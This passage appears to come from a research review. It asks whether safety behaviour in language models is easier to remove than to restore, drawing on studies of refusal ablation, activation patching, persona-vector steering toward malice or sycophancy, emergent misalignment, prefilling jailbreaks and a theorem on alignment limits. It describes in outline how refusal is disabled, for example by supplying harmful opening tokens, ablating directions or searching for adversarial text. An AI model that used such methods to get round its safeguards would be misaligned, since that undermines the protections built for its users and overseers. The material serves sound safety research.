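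Resistance to ablation can vary even within one model. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals in conversation with refusals when the model acts through tools (external software it can call). It ablates the refusal direction at graded doses and tests both settings on the same prompts. In every model where refusal broke down measurably in both settings, refusal through tools failed at the lower dose. Conversational refusal often survived every usable dose. The weights were the same throughout, so no single dose describes how deeply training installed refusal in those models. The result concerns how broadly refusal holds across settings.

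### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared turning refusal on and turning it off most directly. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it ordinary questions with two possible answers, A and B, and ran each question twice with different prompts. In the answering run, they told the model to reply with exactly A or B. In the refusing run, they told it to withhold the answer "for safety reasons" and output the word REFUSE.

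The model followed both instructions. But even when it refused, a linear classifier could predict the correct answer from its activations with perfect accuracy, so the instruction had kept the answer out of the output without removing it from the activations.

The experimenters then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into the same layer and token position of the other. Copying from the answering run into the refusing run tests whether the model can be made to give the hidden answer (release). Copying the other way tests whether it can be made to refuse again (restoration). If $h^A$ and $h^R$ are the activations at the same place in the answering and refusing runs, the two edits shift the activation by $h^A-h^R$ and $h^R-h^A$, which have the same length. The starting points are also opposite, since one run always answers and the other always refuses. This design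 handles unequal doses and one-sided saturation better than most.

#### What 0.50 means

The first measure is how often the model scores the correct letter higher than the other one. This was 1.00 across layers 16 to 26 after release at only the last token of the prompt, and 0.50 after restoration at the same position. Liu and colleagues call the difference a locality gap and take it as evidence that one position is enough to release an answer but not to suppress it.

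The 0.50 does not support that reading, because this measure cannot distinguish a successful restoration from a failed one. A model with no preference between the two letters picks the correct one half the time, and the refusing run scores 0.50 without any patch. A restoration that worked perfectly would therefore also score 0.50.

One reason to expect these numbers is that a model computes its next token from the last position's final activation. Copying that position late in the network carries over most of what determines the token, so each patch should roughly reproduce the score of the run it came from, which is 1.00 for answering and 0.50 for refusing. The study also measured how strongly the model preferred the correct letter. Restoration reduced that preference, so the single-position patch had some effect that the two-way score could not show.

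#### What the model wrote

The generated text is better evidence. An output counts as an answer if it begins with the correct letter and as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "cannot" or "refuse", so one output can count as both.

| Positions copied | Release: answers / refusals | Restoration: answers / refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 1.00 / 0.50 (layers 22 and 26) | 0.50 / 0.00 (layer 16) |
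| Last two | 0.50 / 0.00 (layer 16) | 0.17 / 0.66 (layer 16) |
| Last three | 1.00 / 0.00 (layers 16 and 22) | 0.00 / 0.84 (layer 16) |

Copying one position made the model give the answer every time but never produced a refusal. Restoring a single position in layer 26 stopped every correct answer and still produced no refusals, so preventing an answer is evidently not enough to make the model refuse.

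The gap narrows if both directions have to meet the same standard. Half of the single-position releases produced both the right letter and a refusal phrase. A clean release, with answers at 1.00 and refusals at 0.00, took three positions, as did the best restoration, which reached 0.84. The clear asymmetry at one position is in how easily the first letter changes.

Copying more positions didn't always help, either. Adding a fourth position to the restoration in layer 16 returned answers to 1.00 and refusals to 0.00. Restoration seems to depend on which positions are copied together, so the number of positions needed is only a rough measure of difficulty.

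Some of the remaining asymmetry may arise because an answer needs only one letter at the start, while a refusal has to include a suitable word or phrase. As a control, the experimenters replaced the instruction to refuse with an instruction to give the wrong letter. Patching then worked equally well in both directions in Qwen, at 1.00, and nearly equally well in Llama-3.1-8B. Strong instructions therefore don't always produce the asymmetry. But right and wrong answers are both one letter long, so the control doesn't rule out the difference in length between answers and refusals as a cause.

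A second control used full sentences that began with A or B. Switching the first letter was again symmetric, but reproducing the exact sentence worked in 17% of cases toward the correct answer and in 100% toward the wrong one. This asymmetry is larger than many reported for refusal, although the task involved no refusal.

The answer format may further bias the comparison in favour of removing refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that making a model answer with a letter weakens refusal by itself.

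#### Other models and other prompts

Of seven models from four families, five showed the same pattern in their generated text. Patching a single position made them answer every time but restored a refusal in at most 17% of cases. In the two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, single-position patches did not change the text in either direction.

Liu and colleagues also tried a single average direction in place of individual patches. They subtracted the answering activations from the refusing ones in 256 pairs and averaged the differences. In Qwen2.5-7B, this direction accounted for 84% to 89% of the size of the differences, depending on the layer. Adding half of the average difference in layer 16 cut answers from 100% to zero, but explicit refusals reached 84% only when they added twice the average. In the two Gemma models they tested, removing the direction produced answers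 but adding it didn't produce refusals. In the larger Qwen models, neither edit did anything even though the direction was still prominent, so a strong pattern in the activations doesn't guarantee control over behaviour.

The most relevant test for safety training used harmful requests written as speeches, online threads and blog posts. It kept the 66 cases in which the model's behaviour was stable. The asymmetry was modest in layer 16, where release succeeded in 64% of cases and restoration in 45%, but extreme in layer 22 (62% and 2%) and layer 26 (59% and 0%). A larger set of 283 cases gave similar results, although 253 of them were speeches.

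#### An instruction is not safety training

In the main task, a sentence in the prompt causes the refusal. The questions are harmless, and a model that follows instructions well would decline to answer them even if its developers had never trained it to refuse harmful requests. Both runs also use the same weights, so an asymmetry can arise without any difference in safety training. The main result measures how widely an instruction's effect is spread across token positions in the prompt, which is a kind of representational spread rather than token depth.

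Wang and colleagues found that the safety direction barely affected instructed refusal, which is another reason not to treat instructed refusal as a stand-in for safety refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, their vectors for general refusal, built from replies, had some success inducing refusal but failed to remove it. In the same model, removing Liu and colleagues' average direction, built from pairs of instructions, cut refusals from 100% to zero, and the model gave every answer. If the choice of vector can reverse the asymmetry within one model, the asymmetry is poor evidence about that model's training.

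Liu and colleagues suggest that post-training may spread refusal across the network while leaving the answers mostly intact. They acknowledge that they did not test this. A test would require versions of one base model with different post-training, such as one with only supervised fine-tuning and one that also went through reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning text as a second support

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can help sustain a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models it covers. It also finds refusal harder to separate from general ability in these models than in ordinary chat models, so some of the increase may come from damage to general ability.

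In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning and steering each affect refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the model normally refused. When they kept its original reasoning and steered away from refusal while it wrote the final answer, it complied with 39%. Compliance rose to 70% when they deleted the reasoning and steered again, and to 94% when they let the model write new reasoning under steering. When they turned steering off and supplied the reasoning that the steered model had written, it complied with 48%.

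Each support appears able to sustain many refusals when the other is removed. If steering and altered reasoning overturned refusals independently, at their separate rates of 39% and 48%, combining them would succeed about 68% of the time. The combination succeeded 94% of the time, so the model must have refused many requests after losing only one support but complied after losing both.

The 70% result is less clear. The experimenters never deleted the reasoning without also steering, so the deletion alone might account for some of the increase. The study's automatic judge was also imperfect, correctly identifying 84% of refusals and 88% of compliant answers in a set of 50 hand-labelled responses. Errors of that size could not explain the gap between 39% and 94%, though that gap comes from only one model.

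With the same steering vector, this model's refusal looks fairly persistent if its reasoning stays fixed and very weak if the model can rewrite that reasoning, so a steering test of a reasoning model has to specify which condition it uses. The experiment can't show an asymmetry because it covers only the removal of refusal. We don't know whether the original reasoning would resist a push toward refusing harmless requests just as strongly.

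### What training changed in the network

Unlike these experiments, *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Hongliang Liu, 2026) compares a model before and after safety training, though on a small scale. The study examines neurons, the individual units in a layer. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, called its write direction, to the activations passed to later layers. Some neurons control refusal so strongly that changing just one can stop the model from refusing.

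Hongliang Liu looked up seven of these neurons in the corresponding base models. In the Qwen models, post-training had barely changed the neurons' write directions, with cosine similarities above 0.998. But it had increased the difference between their responses to harmful and harmless requests, by a factor of 4 for one neuron and 1,650 for another. In Llama, post-training had rewritten one neuron's write direction. A neuron involved in arithmetic showed no such increase on safety prompts, which suggests that post-training didn't amplify everything.

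Steering the refusal neurons in the base models changed what they wrote but not whether they answered. The study proposes that pretraining had already produced a weak signal distinguishing harmful requests, and that alignment training amplified it until it controlled whether the model answered. It presents this as an interpretation supported by evidence, not an established mechanism.

The comparison is evidence about when training introduces a trait. If the interpretation is right, models learn to recognize harmful requests mostly in pretraining and to refuse them mostly in post-training. A small edit could then disable refusal by interfering with the amplified signal, while inducing refusal in a base model would require creating the gate that links recognition to refusal. This asymmetry would come from the gate and reveal little about how hard refusal is to reverse.

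The evidence for amplification is weak, and the choice of neurons probably exaggerates the effect. The study selects neurons partly because they respond very differently to contrasting prompts in the finished model, so their signals will tend to look larger there than in the base model. A ratio such as 1,650 can also result from an original signal close to zero. Choosing neurons at random, or by their response in the base model, would give a fairer estimate of how much alignment training amplified the signal.

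## Steering character traits up and down

Refusal is a narrow behaviour, because a reply either declines the request or doesn't. Researchers can also steer traits that affect the whole answer, such as malice, sycophancy and dependability. Traits that safety training never targeted, such as humour or sociability, are useful controls. If they show the same asymmetry as malice, safety training probably isn't the cause.

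### How a persona vector works

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method starts from a plain description of a trait, which a capable language model turns into five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it not to. According to *Steering at the Source*, the model then answers 20 questions under every prompt, for 200 answers in total. For malice, one question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Researchers then build the persona vector like any other steering vector, by comparing the answers that show the trait with those that don't.

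Two features of this recipe limit what it can reveal about depth. Researchers can build the vector only if the model acts out the trait, so they get no vector from a model that refuses. The vector's length also depends on how different the two sets of answers were, so unless researchers rescale it, a coefficient of 1 means stronger steering for some traits than for others.

### A map of 53 traits

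Zeng and colleagues built persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover the conduct of a therapist, general personality, primary-school teaching and work as an autonomous agent. The experimenters steered toward each trait at five strengths and had a judge model rate the answers from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits by two numbers, the average score without steering ($B$) and the average gain at the strongest dose ($\Delta$):

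- *natural*, if $B \ge 70$ and $\Delta \le 10$
- *steerable*, if $B < 70$ and $\Delta \ge 10$
- *intractable*, if $B < 70$ and $\Delta \le 10$, or if the recipe yields no usable vector

Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and one intractable one. gpt-oss-20b had 18 steerable traits, 29 natural ones and five intractable ones, and the recipe failed for one more, malice. All nine agentic traits, including resourcefulness and autonomy, were natural in both models. Steering had the largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

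The definition of "natural" mostly captures saturation rather than how deeply training installed a trait. A trait that starts above 90 cannot gain more than 10 points, however strongly it responds to the vector. Zeng and colleagues also predicted the labels from the unsteered answers alone, with 92.5% accuracy in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. This could save a lot of computing, but it also means that steering added little information beyond the starting scores.

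The sweep used only positive doses, so it doesn't test whether steering in the negative direction would remove a natural trait. An experiment that applied two vectors at once is slightly more relevant. In 40 of 171 pairs of personality traits in Qwen3-8B, steering both traits together lowered each one's score by more than 20 points compared with steering it alone. None of those 40 pairs included a natural trait. But each trait in a pair was also being increased by its own vector, and only three of the 19 traits were natural.

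The agentic result depends on the test format as well. The models answered written questions about what they would do, for instance after a teammate had stopped work. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) ran a different model through 1,800 simulated agent tasks. Without steering, 78% of its actions were requests for the user's help. Steering toward autonomy cut those requests and raised the number of independent actions by about one standard deviation. This doesn't contradict the map, because the models differ. But a trait that looks saturated in written answers may still have plenty of room to increase in agent tasks.

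Malice shows that a trait labeled "intractable" may still be inducible. When the system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to build a malice vector. Zeng and colleagues therefore built the vector in a publicly available copy that someone had fine-tuned to complete tasks regardless of honesty or consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its malice score to 61.6 at the best layer. The standard deviation was 44.4, close to the highest possible for that average, so most answers must have been either very malicious or hardly malicious. In the answers that stayed civil, the model's written reasoning often identified that it was heading toward harmful content, and the model then changed course.

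So the safety training blocked extraction of the vector much more effectively than it blocked the trait. But Zeng and colleagues did not try random vectors of the same length, so some of the effect may not be specific to malice.

### Resistance or a full scale?

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered a small Qwen chat model in both directions, using vectors for both ends of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. At a dose of +1, self-interest rose from 7.7 to 12.6 and compassion from 90.8 to 95.9, gains of 4.9 and 5.1 points. They label self-interest "resisted" and conclude that safety training actively prevents it. They label compassion "aligned" and attribute small gains in such traits to scores that were already near the maximum.

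Treating the ratings as percentages gives a rough conversion to log-odds. The last two columns below show the resulting shifts from the unsteered score.

| Trait | Score at −1 | Score at 0 | Score at +1 | Shift at −1 | Shift at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | −0.50 | +0.55 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | −1.41 | +5.19 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | −1.01 | +1.92 |
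| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | −1.35 | +0.86 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | −1.87 | +0.03 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | −3.01 | +0.14 |

Self-interest moved somewhat less than compassion, by 0.55 against 0.86. At a dose of +2, the shifts were nearly equal, at 1.15 and 1.22. These results therefore don't support the claim that one trait resists steering while the other is merely already near its maximum.

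Self-interest moved much less than carelessness, which started even lower. Lack of room can't explain the difference. Safety training could, but then subtracting the vector should have shifted self-interest more than adding it, since subtraction pushes the same way as the training. Instead, the two shifts were about equal, and both were small. This is at least as consistent with a weak vector as with strong resistance from training.

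The labels also seem to depend on the results. In one appendix, Feng and colleagues describe carelessness as a trait that alignment training didn't directly target, which would explain why it was easy to induce. In another, they list it among traits that conflict with safety training and credit their method with overcoming the conflict. The second appendix covers Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the "antagonistic" trait reached 4.75 out of 5. This is their new name for the uncooperative end of the dimension that includes self-interest. The model and the test were different, but such strong induction is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety training blocks antisocial traits.

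Safety training is unlikely to have caused one asymmetry in the table. Sociability started near the middle of the scale, and the same vector moved it almost twice as far up as down. Dependability and calm, by contrast, fell a long way and hardly rose. For dependability, saturation may explain this even after the conversion. Its score stayed between 92.7 and 93.7 at doses of 0, +1 and +2, while sociability reached 97.7, so the judge may rarely give more than about 94 for dependability. Two other judge models gave similar scores, so the result isn't specific to one judge, but all three could share the same ceiling.

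Researchers need to compare the same model before and after safety training to attribute any of this to that training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) could do so in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* because the developers of OLMo-3-7B published checkpoints from throughout its training. Usable vectors for malice, sycophancy and rudeness appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. They also applied the same vectors after each stage of post-training, scaled to a fixed share of the activations' size. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect only for rudeness. The effect for malice and sycophancy fell after direct preference optimization, and later reinforcement learning changed little.

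This is better evidence that a particular stage of safety training makes malice harder to induce. But because the effects are differences in average rating, preference training may have made the model less responsive to the vector, or it may have lowered the baseline so far that the same push produces a smaller measured effect. The experiments only pushed toward the traits, so they don't show whether removal became easier. In a second model, Apertus-8B, post-training generally weakened steering less, but it made most of the early malice vectors almost useless.

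Steering toward a trait can also change safety behaviour that the trait score doesn't measure. In the Qwen model, Feng and colleagues found that the inventiveness vector raised compliance with harmful requests from 25.3% to 29.8%, while the self-interest vector raised it only to 25.9%. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) applies vectors during fine-tuning to stop the training data from instilling a trait. With the hallucination vector, the attack success rate fell sharply in all three models, mostly at doses where the hallucination score was still above 96%, so refusal changed well before hallucination did.

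### Where the text falls apart

Chen and colleagues had mainly subtracted vectors to suppress unwanted traits. *Steering at the Source* tests both inducing and suppressing six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a judge rating the coherence of the text as well as the trait. Coherence eventually fell in both directions, but it fell at lower steering strengths and more steeply when the vector induced an extreme persona than when it suppressed one.

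The collapse was largely undetectable on standard benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at doses that had already made the text incoherent. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, worsened about equally in both directions in the Qwen model. Scores on an instruction-following test fell modestly, but too late to warn of the collapse. A study that checks only MMLU could therefore report that it had successfully steered a model toward malice when the model was producing nonsense.

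When steering makes a model's answers incoherent, the model can appear to resist a trait such as malice, which can distort comparisons of inducing and removing it. If researchers discard the incoherent answers, they lose the strong doses sooner when inducing the trait than when removing it, so the trait looks hard to induce. If they keep those answers, the judge may give the broken text a low trait score, with much the same effect.

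The asymmetry held for all six personas, including a humorous and a passionate one as well as an evil one, so it isn't specific to safety. *Steering at the Source* proposes that inducing an extreme persona takes the model outside the range of text it normally produces, while suppressing one moves it back toward neutral answers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) offers similar evidence. Misaligned behaviours reached lower peak scores than imitations of character types and faded at smaller doses, but so did ordinary personality traits.

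Some of the difficulty of inducing a persona comes from the steering method, including where researchers apply the vector. In each model, three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) were mainly responsible for producing a persona. Steering only those heads induced the traits with much less damage than steering the whole activation.

### Features that restore good behaviour

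In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupré la Tour studied models that became broadly malicious when fine-tuned on bad advice. To find what the fine-tuning had switched off, Dupré la Tour used a sparse autoencoder with two million features to compare activations before and after it, then took the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most and tried adding each one back to the misaligned models.

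Several of them restored good behaviour. Most of the ten strongest related to answering questions or giving advice. The strongest is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply, and adding it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model.

Subtracting the best restoring features from the original model had a much weaker effect, often doing little to misalign it. Features for misaligned personas, by contrast, worked in both directions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had already reported that adding them made GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made misaligned models behave better. Dupré la Tour infers that misaligned-persona features drive misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

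On this reading the asymmetry is good news, since a model that loses one of its assistant features doesn't become malicious. But the two interventions start from different models, the original and a fine-tuned copy, and a floor effect could produce much the same pattern. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that strengthening one suppressed feature in a misaligned Llama model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%, a shift of 2.9 in log-odds. If the original model gave one misaligned answer in 1,000, an equal shift in the other direction would leave that rate below 2%, which would look like almost no effect. The persona features did raise the rate above this floor, so they must have been stronger in that direction, but this doesn't yet show that they play a different role from the assistant features.

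The asymmetry may also arise because steering toward the assistant character has a more specific target than steering away from it. When Dupré la Tour subtracted the strongest assistant feature, GPT-5 described the resulting answers as creative, abstract and whimsical. A model can stop sounding like a helpful assistant in many ways, few of them malicious. Adding the feature to a misaligned model pushes it toward one well-defined character that the developers had trained at length.

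The protection may also be redundant. If a dozen features each support good behaviour, subtracting one leaves eleven in place. Subtracting several at once would show whether the model then misbehaves. Selection could also exaggerate the contrast, because these features stood out for how strongly they restored alignment, and features that score highest on one test tend to do less well on another. But selection can't fully explain the contrast, because the persona features remained effective in both directions.

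Results from the open models support only part of the division into drivers and protectors. Strengthening suppressed features worked well in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2. But the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to reverse it across all the kinds of bad advice tested. Features that drive misalignment evidently do not always work in both directions.

### The Assistant Axis

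To find the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters, from lawyers to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each. They subtracted the mean activation over all characters from the mean for the default Assistant. Steering along the resulting direction changes how readily a model stays in its usual character. When steered slightly away from the Assistant, a Qwen model asked to act as an economist generated a claim to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, models often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

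Lu and colleagues also tested steering in both directions on prompts that assign the model a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions asked plainly. Steering toward the Assistant reduced harmful answers substantially, while steering away raised them only slightly. This is weak evidence that harmlessness is easier to restore than to remove, because the prompts had already removed most of it, leaving the harmful rate much more room to fall than to rise. With the plain questions, the rate would have had more room to rise than to fall.

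Lu and colleagues base their claim that models are loosely tethered to the Assistant persona more on conversations than on steering. Models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and editing tasks but moved away from it in therapy-like talks and in discussions of their own nature. The user's latest message predicted much of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that substantial drift can also occur in very long coding sessions, in models from ten organisations, and that a single reminder largely restores the usual manner. If a few messages can move a model off its persona and one reminder brings it back, the persona responds easily to context in both directions, but we learn little from this about how much training it would take to reverse the persona.

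Nor is distance from the Assistant the same as harm. Angels and demons lie about equally far from it, and the demon gives more harmful answers. Still, Lu and colleagues could use the axis as a one-sided safeguard. Their "activation capping" checks the component of the activation $h$ along the axis $v$ and raises it to a floor $\tau$ whenever it falls below:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

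Applying this method at several layers cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests. The method does not change the activation when the model is already Assistant-like enough, so it avoids pushing a saturated trait further.

The axis is less pronounced in some languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that Assistant vectors built in languages with little training data are about half as long as those built in well-resourced languages. The Assistant stands out less from other characters in the low-data languages, which suggests a limit on how broadly training installed it. Using the same steering coefficient in every language would also add vectors of different sizes.

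Steering can also fail because the vector doesn't capture what training changed. *Social Priors* (2026) reports experiments with copies of Qwen3-32B trained toward prosocial or antisocial behaviour. Steering along a direction that combined Lu and colleagues' role and trait vectors neither reproduced the effects of training in the original model nor undid them in the copies. It changed the amount of money the models handed over by at most nine cents. It is more likely that the vector did not match what training had changed than that the newly trained dispositions were immovable.

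### Recovering in mid-answer

Some models also resist steering while it is still being applied. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward something irrelevant. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered with a vector for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a passable explanation.

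The experimenters set each dose so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved in 3.8%, while the four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of nearly 7,900 unsteered answers contained a restart, so the steering caused the restarts. The count misses any recovery that happened without an explicit restart.

Much of this seems to be ordinary proofreading. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did and succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about half for the steered model. Reading the off-topic text was enough to trigger a correction, without sensing the vector. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Under continued steering, text with no helpful opening scored 8.7 for relevance, text following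 a clean on-topic passage scored 30.4, and text following the model's own correction scored 54.5. The correction helped more than an equal length of relevant text did, perhaps because its wording gave the model a clearer signal to return to the topic.

These experiments don't link the resistance to safety training, since the vectors were for topics such as cooking and the prompts were harmless. A simple instruction to get back on track raised the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%, so a tendency to stay on task may be enough to explain the resistance. That tendency would also work against helpful steering, such as a vector meant to make the model more honest or more cautious.

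Under the malice vector, gpt-oss-20b identified harmful content while reasoning and turned away from it, which is the closest example here of a safety-specific recovery. But it may have been correcting a departure from its task as much as from its values. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering toward harmful content to future work. If safety training adds its own resistance to steering, a model should recover more often when steered toward harm than when steered toward cooking, at steering strengths that degrade the first attempt equally. That difference should be smaller in a copy of the model without safety training.

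## Prompts and jailbreaks as pressure on a disposition

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It shows that the model can still give the harmful answer after training, and that its disposition to refuse fails to cover at least one kind of input. It does not show how much training it would take to reverse that disposition.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they reveal about a model's disposition, since one may extract a single useless answer while another works on almost any request. Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

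### The first few tokens of a reply

Many jailbreaks work by changing how the reply begins. Qi and colleagues measured token depth on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At position $k$ of an answer, the divergence between the aligned chat model and its base model is

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

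Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and each $\pi$ is a model's probability distribution over the next token. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, this divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, so once a harmful answer has started, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

Refusal is fragile for this reason. When the experimenters supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from almost never giving harmful answers to giving them 42% of the time. Supplying 40 tokens raised the rate to 57%. Other attacks exploit the same weakness less directly, by searching for text that makes an agreeable opening likely or by sampling many replies until one does not open with a refusal.

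Opening words can also make a model safer. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", a shift of 4.6 in log-odds. It had already learned from pretraining text that people who open with a refusal seldom go on to help. The chat model's starting rate was too close to zero to measure well, but if it was 1%, the five harmful tokens shifted it by 4.3, about as far in the opposite direction. This near-symmetry fits the removable-gate explanation.

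Qi and colleagues also explain why training concentrates on the opening of a reply. People who write example answers don't start helping with a bombing and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for replies it produces. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

To supply the missing lesson, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of recovery from a bad start. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier replies, to keep its other behaviour stable. The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, and attacks succeeded less often:

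| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for added text, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated search for added text, other requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, same requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, other requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

General ability hardly changed. The protection was strong against supplied openings, which closely resemble the new training examples, but the automated search still succeeded half as often as before on the same requests. Training refusals to persist across more tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that they withstand a wider range of attacks. The added depth also took little training, which suggests that the original refusals were shallow because of what the training examples covered rather than because the developers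 had trained too little overall.

### Why training changes later positions less

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the pattern arises during training. Early tokens receive a stronger training signal, they argue, partly because they influence everything that follows, and this leaves safety training incomplete at later positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 near the twentieth token.

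A simpler cause may contribute. The base model already continues a refusal well once it has started one, so it has little left to learn from the later tokens.

Bach and colleagues look for incomplete learning by counting base-favoured tokens, which are tokens that have a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model. Harmful contexts had more of them than harmless ones, at 45 against 30 early in the reply and 35 against 25 later. The count alone is a poor indicator of incomplete learning because probabilities must sum to one, so any training that makes some tokens more likely leaves others base-favoured. The count was highest at the start of the reply, where training had changed the model most, and the most common base-favoured tokens were punctuation and formatting. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences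 may be unrelated to safety training.

Bach and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. When they penalised, during generation, tokens favoured by the base model, the success rate of attacks that supplied a four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most general benchmark scores changed by about a point or less. They then trained a similar penalty into four models and tested them with longer harmful openings. Success fell from 23.0% to 0.5% in Llama-2, from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen 3, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen 2.5. In log-odds, it fell by 4.8 in Qwen 3 and 2.0 in Qwen 2.5. Because the same method helped these models so unequally, weak training at later positions probably doesn't fully explain their vulnerability.

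### A long enough prompt

Even a model that almost never misbehaves may be open to some prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this claim. They treat the model's output distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$, the weight of the bad component, very small. Now suppose that the prompt consists of sentences typical of $P_-$. By Bayes' rule, each sentence is evidence that the text comes from the bad component. If the two components differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least $\beta$ per sentence, then after $n$ sentences the log-odds of the bad component average at least

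$$\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\beta n$$

This is a baseline plus a dose, as in the logistic example earlier, with $\beta$ converting sentences into log-odds. However small $\alpha$ is, a long enough prompt outweighs it. The theorem gives a sufficient length:

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is how close the model's average behaviour score must come to a fixed bad level.

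Suppressing the bad component gives little protection because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. Making the bad component a million times rarer adds 13.8 to $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which lengthens the prompt by about three sentences if $\beta$ is 5 and by less than one if $\beta$ is 20. So a jailbreak of a few sentences can work even if training made the behaviour extremely rare.

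Training may also affect $\beta$. Its estimated value for a chat model was about five times that for the pretrained model. From this, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. If they are right, training that separates good behaviour from bad more sharply could make a model easier to jailbreak, and the success of a short jailbreak prompt would be a misleading sign of weak training.

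A second theorem shows that placing a safety prompt of $m$ sentences before the attack raises the attack length sufficient to cause misbehaviour by about $(\beta'/\beta)\,m$, plus smaller terms, where $\beta'$ is an upper limit on the divergence per sentence. In a test on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the default safety prompt delayed misbehaviour by about one sentence. The model's earlier refusals in a conversation have a similar effect, since they add well-behaved text to its context.

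These results don't show that harm is easier to induce than caution. The prompt lengths they give are sufficient for an attack, but shorter attacks may exist, so the lengths can't be used to compare the strength of hostile and cautious text. If the matching assumptions hold for the good component, the first argument also works with the labels swapped, and enough well-behaved text draws out good behaviour. Any asymmetry must come from the starting weights or from a difference in $\beta$ between the two directions.

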